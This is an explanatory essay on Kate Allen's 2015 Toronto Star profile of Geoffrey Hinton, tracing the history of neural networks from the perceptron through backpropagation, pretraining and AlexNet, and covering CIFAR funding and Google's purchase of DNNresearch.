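# Kate Allen's 2015 Toronto Star profile of Geoffrey Hinton and the rise of deep learning

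## What the article was and who wrote it

In April 2015 the *Toronto Star*, a Canadian daily newspaper, published a long feature by Kate Allen headlined "How a Toronto professor's research revolutionized artificial intelligence". The professor was Geoffrey Hinton, who studied neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Most AI researchers had dismissed neural networks for much of Hinton's career, but by 2015 large technology companies were building products on them. Allen set out to explain to general readers how that had happened.

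University of Toronto Magazine reported in 2015 that Hinton, born in England in 1947, studied psychology at Cambridge and artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, joined the University of Toronto in 1987 and added a part-time post at Google in 2013. He became more widely known later. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he left Google in 2023 over the risks of rapid AI development and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries behind machine learning with neural networks.

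Allen was the Star's science and technology reporter. In 2017, after five weeks as one of York University's first science communicators in residence, she gave an interview to YFile, the university's news site. She said reporters on a daily paper can easily stick to stories that reach them as press releases, but she preferred to look for ones nobody had reported. She hoped to write more long features on research and fewer short items timed to new studies. The Hinton profile already fits that description, since its opening scene took place nearly three years before the Star printed it. Asked which subject she would now choose for a doctorate, Allen picked wildlife and conservation biology, and her later work did move towards the environment. National Newspaper Awards' *Toronto Star wins Project of the Year for Alice Munro coverage* (2025) lists her as a finalist for beat reporting, for a 2024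 portfolio on climate change.

### Rules, examples and layers

From the 1950s onwards, most people in the field worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down rules and facts for the machine to reason with. *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a 2016 New York Times magazine feature about neural networks at Google, gives the example of recognising cats in photographs. A programmer defines a cat as having four legs, pointed ears, whiskers and a tail, and the machine separates the picture into parts and checks them against the definition. It then misclassifies a Scottish Fold, a breed whose ears droop, as not a cat. The programmer can add exceptions for folded ears and for a cat sitting on its legs, but there is no obvious end to the exceptions.

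Symbolic AI did well where the rules are clear, as in chess and mathematics, but badly at translation, because a language tends to have as many exceptions as rules. A symbolic program was liable to translate "minister of agriculture" as "priest of farming".

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and the network learns these weights from examples. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. If two neighbours each send it the value 1, over connections with weights of 0.8 and −0.3, the total is 0.5. If the second weight were −0.9, the total would be −0.1, and in many designs the unit would then pass on nothing.

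A programmer can train such a network to recognize cats without defining what a cat is. The network takes in the pixels of a photograph as numbers and produces an answer. At first the weights are random, so the answers are useless. Each training photograph has a correct label, and the training program compares the answer with the label and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. After a great many photographs, the network can classify pictures that were not in the training set. Its knowledge of cats is spread across all the weights rather than stored in one place in the computer's memory.

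One drawback is that people can't understand a table of several million weights by looking at it, whereas anyone can read a written rule and see why it failed. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) writes that it has become clearer since the 1980s that people struggle to understand what is going on inside neural networks, and therefore to predict exactly what they will do.

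Wright also admits that he badly misjudged the approach. When he interviewed Hinton for *The Wilson Quarterly* in 1983, he assumed, as most people in AI did, that a human would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine before it could use language well. The large language models behind today's chatbots start training without anything like a dictionary. They develop a way of representing meaning as they learn to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

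Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. The word "deep" refers to these layers, not to depth of understanding. The units in a network are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. In The New York Times' example, the first layer of an image-recognition network detects edges, the next detects patterns of edges such as circles and rectangles, and a later one detects the patterns of circles and rectangles that make up a face.

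More layers let a network find more complicated patterns but make it harder to train, because any weight in any layer could be at fault when the answer is wrong. Backpropagation deals with this by working out how much each weight contributed to the error, but for years computers and datasets were too small for it to impress many people.

### An intern at 64

This description of Allen's article is based on published quotations and summaries. The article's opening lines appear in *How a Toronto professor’s research revolutionized artificial intelligence* (2015), a notice from the University of Toronto's media office. Allen begins in the summer of 2012, when Hinton, aged 64, left his home in Toronto's Annex neighbourhood to become an intern at Google. He received a propeller beanie marked "Noogler", Google's name for a new employee, and attended orientation sessions with mostly millennials,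 who seemed to regard him, in his words, as a "geriatric imbecile".

This works well as a way into a difficult subject. Readers of the Star know the Annex, the joke requires no technical knowledge, and they already know from the headline that the old man in the silly hat understands the subject better than anyone else in the room. Allen is also careful to present the insult as Hinton's own phrase, his guess at what the younger recruits were thinking.

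The facts of the scene are right, but the job title, intern, is misleading. Hinton did not turn 65 until December 2012, so the age is correct. He told Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist who interviewed him for a podcast on the history of machine learning, that he spent that summer working with Jeff Dean, one of the engineers who had started Google's neural-network group, Google Brain. The group had recruited him for his expertise. The New York Times reported that he wanted to leave his university post for only three months, and that Google had to hire him as an intern for "arcane contractual reasons." Without that explanation, a reader could easily picture an elderly professor starting again at the bottom of a company that did not know what to do with him. He later became a Google vice-president, according to his University of Toronto profile.

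The New York Times tells the orientation story at more length. The leader would tell everyone to type in their LDAP, a user login, and Hinton would have to ask a helper what an LDAP was. At lunchtime, somebody in the queue called out that they had taken his course and asked what he was doing there. "After that, it was all right," Hinton told the reporter.

Some of the retellings are less reliable than Allen's. In the Times version, the 25-year-olds who snicker at Hinton have only ever known deep learning as the indispensable part of AI. That is hard to believe of the summer of 2012, because the same feature puts the number of academics working on neural networks at a few dozen in early 2011, and AlexNet, the Toronto image-recognition network that changed many researchers' minds, won its contest a few months after Hinton's orientation. The investor Jordan Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton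 and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, mentions the "64-year-old intern" straight after the auction of Hinton's company, as if the auction had led to the internship, but the internship came first. Hinton told Mitchell that he had got along very well with Dean that summer, and that this mattered more to him than a higher price when companies bid for his company.

### From Rosenblatt to the present

The fullest account of the rest of the article is *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* (2015), Cynthia Murrell's post on ArnoldIT's Beyond Search blog. By her summary, Allen traces the neural network from Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1958, through a period of scepticism, to its "recent warm embrace" by the AI field. Rosenblatt was a Cornell psychologist who built an early neural network, the Perceptron. Murrell, perhaps following Allen, gives him too much credit by saying he conceived the idea. Warren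 McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of simple artificial neurons could carry out logical operations. Rosenblatt is still a sensible starting point for a newspaper history, because his machine could learn and its failure to match the publicity did lasting damage to the field's reputation.

Murrell directly quotes Allen's account of the recovery, which runs from two 2006 papers, through bigger data sets and graphics processors built for video games, to systems that beat rivals engineers had been adjusting for decades. Allen explains that researchers rebranded the method as deep learning because the "new nets had more layers of computation". She ends the passage with "Neural nets were back." The writing is brisk and confident, and compresses a good deal of disputed history into one paragraph.

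Allen extends the credit beyond Hinton, which is less usual in a profile. She writes that anyone in machine learning will probably name Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Yann LeCun as the people who kept neural-network research alive, but that those three are likely to name CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR used public and private money to give scientists time for ambitious questions and to bring different disciplines together. The shift of credit to CIFAR is a reversal like the one in the opening scene, where the apparent novice proves to be the expert. It also widens the article's subject from Hinton's life to the kind of support that allows an unpopular idea to survive.

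According to Murrell, Allen also argues for saying "machine learning" rather than "AI", and she describes some of the uses of deep learning by 2015, including Hinton's own work at Google and the university. Hinton told Mitchell that speech recognition with neural networks reached Android phones in 2012, so many of Allen's readers would already have owned one such product without knowing it. Murrell reports that Allen sketches both sides of the debate over the dangers of AI. In the lines Murrell quotes, which concern work, some people in the field expect algorithms to take over rote tasks and free humans for higher-order thinking, while others expect machines to do better at everything except creative tasks.

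### How people received it in 2015

Robohub, a robotics news website, posted a link to the article on 17 April 2015. According to the post's summary line, research with neural networks had taken off "with a $400-million boost from Google". The figure probably refers to Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind, which the press reported at about that price. It cannot be what Google paid for Hinton's own company, which was closer to a tenth of that. In the same post, *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence*, the site's editor-at-large, Hallie Siegel (2015), praised the story's depth and said it showed the importance of funding basic research and of not always concentrating on applications. That is a reasonable reading, since the practical benefits in the story took decades to arrive, though a single success cannot show how many other long-term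 projects failed.

The University of Toronto's media office circulated the article three days later. It filed the opening paragraph under "Media Releases", although Allen disliked getting her stories from media releases. The university had an obvious interest in a flattering feature about its own professor, and it evidently liked the story of Hinton as an intern. When The New York Times ran its longer piece the following year, the media office circulated that too, and University of Toronto's *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) highlighted the description of Hinton as "the unlikely intern".

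Murrell's post followed on 11 May. She called the feature thoughtful, cheered for CIFAR and recommended that interested readers look up the full article. Like Siegel and the media office, she passed on Allen's history without checking it against other accounts. On whether people are developing AI at their peril, she supposed the answers would come eventually and said she was more excited than scared.

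## How neural networks went from the margins to the centre

Allen begins her history of neural networks in 1958 with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. The perceptron learned to sort patterns, such as simple images, into classes by correcting its weights after each mistake. It could adjust only one layer of weights. Rosenblatt put a layer of fixed, random connections in front of that layer, but Hinton said this made little difference to what the machine could do when Vassilis Galanos interviewed him in June 2024 for a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh. Rosenblatt's procedure was still guaranteed to find a set of weights that solved a problem if one existed.

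### What Minsky and Papert showed

For some very simple problems, no such set of weights exists. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of these limits. The best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose a single unit switches on when its total input exceeds a threshold t, and the two inputs reach it over weights a and b. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. Either input alone must switch it on, so a and b must each be greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off. More training can't help, because no choice of weights and threshold meets all these conditions.

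Adding one unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network with one such "hidden" unit. Its threshold is 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2. If one input is active, the total is 1 and the output comes on, but if both are active, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off.

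Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units could do this, but they lacked a way to learn the weights, since a training example shows what the output should be but not what a hidden unit should do. Near the end of the book they gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Garson O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was a bad guess, but Minsky and Papert labelled it as a guess, and the readers who took it for a theorem deserve some of the blame.

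When Hinton arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, other students asked why he bothered with neural networks when Minsky and Papert had proved they were nonsense. Hinton told Galanos that the two had shown only that networks with one layer of learned weights had serious limits, and had implied that nobody would find a learning procedure for deeper ones. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks but gave them up around the time Hinton arrived. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he had no results in six months, and each time he needed another six months.

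Besides the proofs, sceptical colleagues pointed to Terry Winograd's thesis, which described a program that could follow English instructions to move blocks around a simulated world. Hinton's network, meanwhile, ran for hours on a computer with about 64 kilobytes of memory, shared among some 40 researchers. A sensible student could have read Minsky and Papert correctly and still chosen symbolic AI. Hinton's account also comes half a century after the events, and from the side that won. He says that everyone in Edinburgh except David Willshaw, another researcher, thought neural networks were a waste of time, but later in the interview he remembers that Aaron Sloman, a visiting fellow, took him seriously.

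The split lasted for decades. Neural networks and AI were "seen as opposing camps", Hinton said in a 2023 radio interview with Brooke Gladstone, *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He was irritated when people started calling neural networks AI after the networks began to work. Allen's case for saying "machine learning" instead of "AI" is therefore related to this older dispute.

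### Correcting every weight

In 1986 Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams of the University of California, San Diego, published backpropagation, a learning procedure for hidden units. They described it in the book chapter with the XOR network and in a shorter paper for *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

Backpropagation calculates how much a network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. A forward pass takes an example through the network to an output. A backward pass then works from the error at the output towards the input, one layer at a time, reusing the results from the layer above. The backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as the forward one, whereas testing changes to the weights one at a time would require a new forward pass for each.

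In a simple example, a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit receives 0.5. It passes positive values on unchanged. The second weight is 0.4, which makes the output 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The target is 1. The loss, which measures the error, is half the squared difference between output and target, or ½ × 0.8² = 0.32.

The backward pass begins with the rate at which the loss changes with the output. This rate is the output minus the target, or 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The second weight multiplies a signal of 0.5, so the rate for that weight is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. To reach the first weight, the calculation goes back through the second weight, 0.4, which gives −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32 at the hidden unit. The input is 1, so the rate for the first weight is also −0.32.

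Both rates are negative, so raising either weight will reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.5, the training program raises the second weight by 0.2, to 0.6, and the first by 0.16, to 0.66. The new output is 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.396, and the loss falls to about 0.18. Real training repeats the same arithmetic over many examples and far more weights.

Backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's. Training may end in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that their networks very rarely got stuck in a bad one, and only when they had barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections provided a way around it. Hinton complained to Galanos that for many years people kept assuming networks would get trapped, without ever checking.

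One experiment in the *Nature* paper used the family trees of 12 English and 12 Italian people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it then answered the other four correctly, though four questions make a very small test. The more interesting result was that one hidden unit came to encode a person's generation and another their branch of the family, although neither was labelled in the data. A perceptron could not have learned these features because its features are fixed in advance.

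### The argument over credit

Backpropagation was older than these papers. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the general method of calculating such rates backwards in 1970, and Paul Werbos, an American researcher, proposed using it to train neural networks in 1974. The *Nature* paper, which has four references, cites neither man. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants of the procedure.

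Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist and neural-network pioneer, has complained for years that Hinton and his circle get credit for other people's inventions, including backpropagation. He is right about the dates. Hinton doesn't claim to have invented backpropagation, and in a 2018 interview he credited the basic idea to David Rumelhart. That doesn't answer Schmidhuber's complaint, because Rumelhart also came after Linnainmaa and Werbos. A better argument for the 1986 work is that its experiments showed hidden units learning useful features, and that it persuaded many other researchers to try the method.

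### Training one layer at a time

Backpropagation worked in 1986, but neural networks still needed reviving twenty years later, partly because computers and datasets were small and partly because the correction tended to fade on its way back through a deep network. Most of the 1986 experiments used units whose output y lies between 0 and 1 on an S-shaped curve. When the correction passes back through such a unit, the formula given by Rumelhart and colleagues multiplies it by y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. Unless large weights make up the loss, five layers of these units shrink the correction to at most about a thousandth of its size, and the layers nearest the input hardly learn.

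Hinton, by then back in Toronto and supported by CIFAR, had a solution in 2006, which was to find good starting weights before using backpropagation at all. The method, now known as pretraining, begins with the input and the first hidden layer. The program trains this pair without labels, adjusting the weights until the activity of the hidden units is enough to reconstruct the input roughly. It then freezes those weights, treats the hidden activity as a new set of data and trains the next layer on that. Once all the layers are in place, backpropagation fine-tunes the whole stack with labelled examples. (The pretraining of today's language models is a different procedure, which trains all the layers together.)

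Pretraining also reduced the need for labels. History of Information's *A More Efficient Way to Teach Individual Layers of Neurons* describes labelling as a major burden of the older technique, since programmers had to label data before they could feed it in. A pretrained network could learn a good deal from unlabelled images or recordings, which are much cheaper to collect.

In the passage quoted by ArnoldIT, Allen credits the revival to two papers that Hinton published in 2006 with a PhD student, Ruslan Salakhutdinov. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists five refereed papers from that year, but only the one in *Science* has Salakhutdinov as an author. The paper that people usually mention alongside it, "A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets", is by Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh. The mistake is understandable, but it leaves out Osindero and Teh.

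Allen also writes that the papers showed how very large networks, "once too slow to be effective", could work much more quickly. Speed was part of the advance, as the word "fast" in one paper's title suggests, but the starting weights were more important. Bad starting weights can prevent a network from ever reaching a good solution, while slowness only delays it.

### A slightly better speech recogniser

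The new method had its first big practical success in speech recognition. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used neural networks for acoustic modelling, the first stage of the process, in which a program works out which speech sounds a recording probably contains. Hinton told Galanos that their networks were "only slightly better" than the existing technology. But engineers had been developing that technology for a long time, so it was remarkable that two students could beat it, and the result made a big impact in the field. Their work reached Android phones in 2012, and neural networks later took over the remaining stages of speech recognition.

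Symbolic AI had already lost once in speech recognition, when a large system built on symbolic rules was beaten by a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical system with a learning algorithm. Hinton recalls that the defeat troubled Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI and his colleague at Carnegie Mellon, even though Newell thought neural networks were nonsense.

The speech work is good evidence for Allen's choice of 2006 as the turning point. Hinton's CV lists a 2009 workshop paper by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, "Deep belief networks for phone recognition", where a "phone" is a speech sound. Deep belief networks were the subject of the 2006 paper with Osindero and Teh, so pretraining led fairly directly to a working product in speech recognition, and much less directly in image recognition.

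### AlexNet and what it left out

Hinton built AlexNet in 2012 with two more of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They entered it in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images that people recruited online had sorted into about 22,000 categories. Hinton told Galanos that AlexNet was "kind of the way the dam broke", after which large numbers of researchers finally switched to neural networks.

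The contest used 1,000 of those categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each program could offer five labels for a picture, and the main score, the top-5 error rate, was the share of pictures for which none of the five was correct. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

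AlexNet had 650,000 units, 60 million parameters (nearly all of them weights) and eight layers with learned weights. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions across the image. A filter that detects an edge in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere. This design also needs far fewer weights. Each filter in the first layer covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the 96 filters together have about 35,000. A single unit connected to the whole image would need 150,528. The other three layers were fully connected and contained most of the parameters.

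A network with 60 million parameters can memorise 1.2 million pictures and then do badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. To reduce overfitting, the team trained the network on random crops and mirror images of the photographs and used a technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network processes a training example, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. They also replaced S-shaped units with ones that output zero for negative totals and pass positive totals on unchanged, like the hidden unit in the worked example above. The correction doesn't shrink as it goes back through an active unit of this kind. In a test on a smaller set of images, a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units.

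AlexNet did not use the unsupervised pretraining of 2006. The team left it out "to simplify our experiments", according to a passage from their paper quoted in a blog post of the same title, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). They still expected it to help, particularly if they could build a much larger network without a matching increase in labelled data. The contest entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, but that training used labels and ordinary backpropagation rather than the 2006 method.

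This complicates Allen's account, in which bigger datasets and graphics processors built on the advance of 2006. Her sequence fits speech recognition fairly well, but in AlexNet, labelled data and fast hardware replaced pretraining, the 2006 technique, and revived mostly backpropagation from the 1980s. Pretraining still helped indirectly. It had drawn students and attention to deep networks, and AlexNet's faster units came from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. Hinton's CV shows that the paper was about improving restricted Boltzmann machines, the two-layer networks used as building blocks in pretraining.

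The hardware's contribution is easier to measure. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, estimates that training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations over 90 passes through the images. Krizhevsky and colleagues did this in five to six days on two graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations at once. The chapter estimates that an ordinary processor of the period would have taken well over a month. It might have taken even longer, since that figure is close to what it would need running constantly at maximum speed. At their maximum speed, the two graphics processors would have finished in less than two and a half days, less than half the time they actually took.

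If each attempt had taken a month or more, AlexNet would have been very hard to design, though not impossible, because researchers learn which designs work by training many versions. Memory was also a limit. Each graphics processor had three gigabytes, tens of thousands of times what Hinton had shared with his colleagues in Edinburgh, but the network still had to be split between two processors. Hinton told Galanos that in the British arguments over AI in the early 1970s, both sides assumed computers would never become a million times faster. He thinks this was reasonable at the time, and that symbolic AI's critics would have been completely right if it had proved true.

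Depth mattered as well as size. Removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers worsened its performance, even though each held no more than 1% of the network's parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that they could get better results simply by waiting for faster processors and bigger datasets. According to the 2016 blog post, a network with 19 layers brought the contest's error rate down to 7.5% in 2014. In 2015, the year of Allen's article, a group of networks with up to 152 layers reduced it to 3.57%.

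## Toronto's role, Canadian funding and the sale to Google

Allen partly credits funding for the survival of neural network research long enough to produce AlexNet. She writes that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun would probably credit CIFAR with keeping the research alive, and Hinton has come close to saying so. Do (2025) quotes him in *Reach 2025*, a CIFAR publication, as saying that he came to Canada "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". But all three men belonged to a CIFAR programme and are grateful for its support, so they are not neutral judges of its role.

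### Why Hinton moved to Toronto

Fraser Mustard, a physician, founded CIFAR in 1982. Its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began the following year. Hinton joined it in 1987, when he left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto.

CIFAR's offer was only one of Hinton's reasons for moving to Canada. Onstad (2018) reports in *Mr. Robot*, a Toronto Life profile, that Hinton, a socialist, objected to the Reagan administration's interference in Central America. He and his wife Ros, a molecular biologist, were planning to adopt two children from South America and disliked the idea of raising them in the United States. He was also uneasy that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research. American politics therefore influenced his move at least as much as Canadian science policy did.

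In their 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation, Hinton and his co-authors thanked the US Office of Naval Research for financial support. Military money had helped pay for the work that made his name, and in Canada he could do his research without it.

CIFAR backed symbolic AI as well as neural networks, so Do gives it too much credit for foresight by writing that it "saw a different future" when others doubted neural networks. Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story*, a promotional history from the region's investment agency, lists Raymond Reiter and Hector Levesque among the researchers Mustard's recruitment drive brought to Toronto. Both worked on symbolic AI and made the university a leader in it. Graeme Hirst, a colleague of theirs and Hinton's, recalls that most AI researchers thought neural networks were going nowhere and that Hinton was "surprisingly dogged" in disagreeing.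 CIFAR seems to have chosen good researchers and let them disagree, which may be a better policy than trying to predict which approach will succeed.

### What CIFAR paid for

Hinton set up a neuroscience unit at University College London between 1998 and 2001, then returned to Toronto. In 2004 he, Bengio, the computer scientist David Fleet and others proposed a new CIFAR programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. According to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, its aim was to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for about ten years. Onstad writes that Hinton started this programme when he first arrived in 1987, which is 17 years too early and makes CIFAR's commitment to neural networks look much longer than it was.

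The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that CIFAR funded the programme with $2.5 million over five years, or $500,000 a year. Split among ten researchers, that would have been $50,000 each a year, enough for a student or two but not for a laboratory.

Much of the money paid for researchers with few colleagues at home to meet one another. In 2005 the programme held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 participants chosen by competition. Hinton lectured on neural networks, a year before he published his work on pretraining. Graham Taylor, then a PhD student, told The Logic that the school was "not glamorous at all". It became an annual gathering for the small groups around Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York. Sandusky says it has more than 2,700 alumni.

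Allen's claim is well supported if keeping research "alive" means keeping a scattered minority of researchers in touch and helping them recruit students, but less so if it means that CIFAR paid for most of the research. From his arrival in 1987, Hinton also received funding from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the federal agency that funds university science.

Hinton gave the two funders equal prominence in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of undated slides from about 2017 for a University of Toronto presentation. A slide titled "How research in Canada precipitated the AI revolution" begins with basic research that the government funded through NSERC and CIFAR from 1987 to 2017. It then lists three breakthroughs: speech recognition at Toronto in 2009, image classification at Toronto in 2012 and machine translation at Montreal in 2014.

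The argument is that governments paid for research with no obvious use, and that after two decades the results came quickly. The dates fit, but they don't prove that the same people would have failed with other funders. The last breakthrough was also less Canadian than the slide suggests, since Sutskever and two colleagues at Google published a similar translation system in the same year. Hinton was also introducing a new institute that had just raised a great deal of public money, so it was natural for him to praise public funding.

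"Precipitated" is still a well-chosen word. It means that Canadian research set off the revolution, and leaves open who invented the ingredients.

### Three people and no product

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever incorporated DNNresearch in 2012 and were its only staff. When Google bought it the next year, Levine noted in *Google buys neural net startup, boosting its speech recognition, computer vision chops* that DNNresearch had not announced any products or services.

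Starting a company with no products can make sense if the founders can sell the company itself. If the three had applied for jobs at Google, it would have paid them salaries. Technology companies will pay far more for a start-up, even when they only want its staff, in a purchase known as an "acqui-hire". The three had just shown with AlexNet that they could do work very few other people could do.

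Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, writes in his 2021 book *Genius Makers* that Hinton auctioned the company in December 2012, during the annual NeurIPS conference on neural networks. According to 3M's review of the book, the four bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then an independent start-up in London. Hinton accepted Google's bid of $44 million, or nearly $15 million for each member of the company.

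In Weights & Biases' podcast interview *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, the host, Lukas Biewald, said this story was the only anecdote in Metz's book that he did not totally believe. Metz replied that it was "100% true". He said he had pieced it together over months, perhaps years, from many people directly involved, checking each person's version against the others. The price, he said, was one of the hardest facts to establish.

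All public reports of the price seem to trace back to Metz. *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021) gives the same $44 million, but it covers a talk by Metz, so it is not independent confirmation. The university's student newspaper, The Varsity, reported in *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013) that the details of the deal had not been made public. Still, the figure rests on accounts from several participants and is much better supported than most reported prices of private companies.

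Metz also explains Google's eagerness. Hinton's work on speech recognition at Microsoft's research laboratory had astonished the staff there, but Microsoft was slow to act on the results. Google could use the technology in Android phones. Larry Page, Google's chief executive at the time, told Alan Eustace, a senior executive, to invest heavily in neural networks before most machine-learning researchers had understood what was happening.

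### The terms

The university announced the purchase on 12 March 2013. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google. Hinton would split his time between his university research and Google, working at its Toronto office and spending several months a year at its California headquarters. The deal would also support his graduate students and protect their freedom to choose their research.

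Hinton told the Toronto Star, in remarks that The Varsity reprinted, that he and his students could work on whatever they liked and publish whenever they liked. These terms were generous, but they made sense for Google because such researchers could easily have gone to a rival that let them publish. Hinton also gained access to more computing power than any university could offer. He said in *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) that he wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation".

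Shortly before the sale, Google had given Hinton's research group $600,000. The Varsity describes this as an investment in the start-up, but the university announced it as a gift to the group.

### The $400 million

The "$400-million boost from Google" in Robohub's post about Allen's article is almost certainly the purchase of DeepMind. Fifteen months earlier, Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, had posted an extract on Robohub from the technology site Re/code, which reported that Google was paying the same $400 million for the London company, largely for its talent.

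The figure comes from a press report. Google confirmed the purchase but would not discuss the price, and Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) noted that Re/code had not given a source for the figure. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gives a range of $400 million to $500 million.

Google bought DNNresearch and DeepMind ten months apart. The two purchases are easy to confuse because Google made both and because DeepMind had itself bid for DNNresearch, Hinton's company. Braun (2014), a machine-learning researcher who discussed both purchases on his blog, remarked that companies had already invested heavily in the field, but not in DeepMind's price range.

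Robohub's wording adds to the confusion because the line ends "in part thanks to Canadian Geoffrey Hinton", and a reader could reasonably conclude that the money went to him, or at least to Canada. It went to DeepMind's owners. Hinton's link to the sale is indirect, in that the success of his methods helped make a company like DeepMind worth buying.

### How much credit Toronto deserves

Toronto's best claim to a role in the rise of deep learning is its students. Dahl and Mohamed made the advance in speech recognition there, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever built AlexNet. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, and Salakhutdinov became director of AI research at Apple. LeCun spent a year in Toronto as one of Hinton's first postdoctoral researchers. Onstad counts dozens of former students in prominent positions at technology companies and universities.

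Hinton's explanation is that he was one of very few professors who believed in neural networks, so every student who shared the belief came to him. "I got to pick from the very best people who had good judgment," he told Onstad, joking that good judgment meant agreeing with him. This helps explain how a small department could do so well. An unpopular subject has few applicants, but a professor who is almost alone in teaching it gets most of the good ones. Canada contributed by keeping Hinton in his post until those students arrived.

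The Economist's *The founding of Maple Valley* (2017) is wrong to say that neural networks "were largely invented not in California but in Canada". Rosenblatt built the perceptron in New York State. The 1986 work on backpropagation was split between Pittsburgh and San Diego, so California has a better claim to it than Canada does. Even Hinton's Nobel Prize recognises research that he began before he moved to Canada. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada’s AI industry celebrates Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize*, traces that research to Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s and the Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network.

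AlexNet was a Toronto achievement that drew on a lot of foreign work. Metz told Biewald that its design was a modified version of LeCun's, and LeCun had developed his convolutional networks mainly at Bell Labs in New Jersey. The ImageNet pictures came from a project led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Nvidia, a Californian company, made the graphics processors.

Researchers elsewhere were close behind Toronto, or ahead of it. In Switzerland, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and won image-recognition contests with them in 2011, the year before AlexNet. The group worked outside the CIFAR programme, so its success is the best evidence that deep learning would have come without Canada. It might have come later, since the Swiss results persuaded far fewer people than AlexNet did.

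Metz thinks Schmidhuber is the classic case of someone who has not had enough credit. Large companies are good at spreading stories about their own researchers, he says, and Hinton's circle had those companies behind it. He tells a story about the name AlexNet, which the original paper does not use. Google had started building its own version of the network and, by company custom, named it WojNet after its engineer, Wojciech Zaremba. When Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever arrived, they objected that Krizhevsky had built the original. They called it AlexNet, and the rest of the field did the same. They were right that Krizhevsky deserved the credit, but being at Google helped them get it for him.

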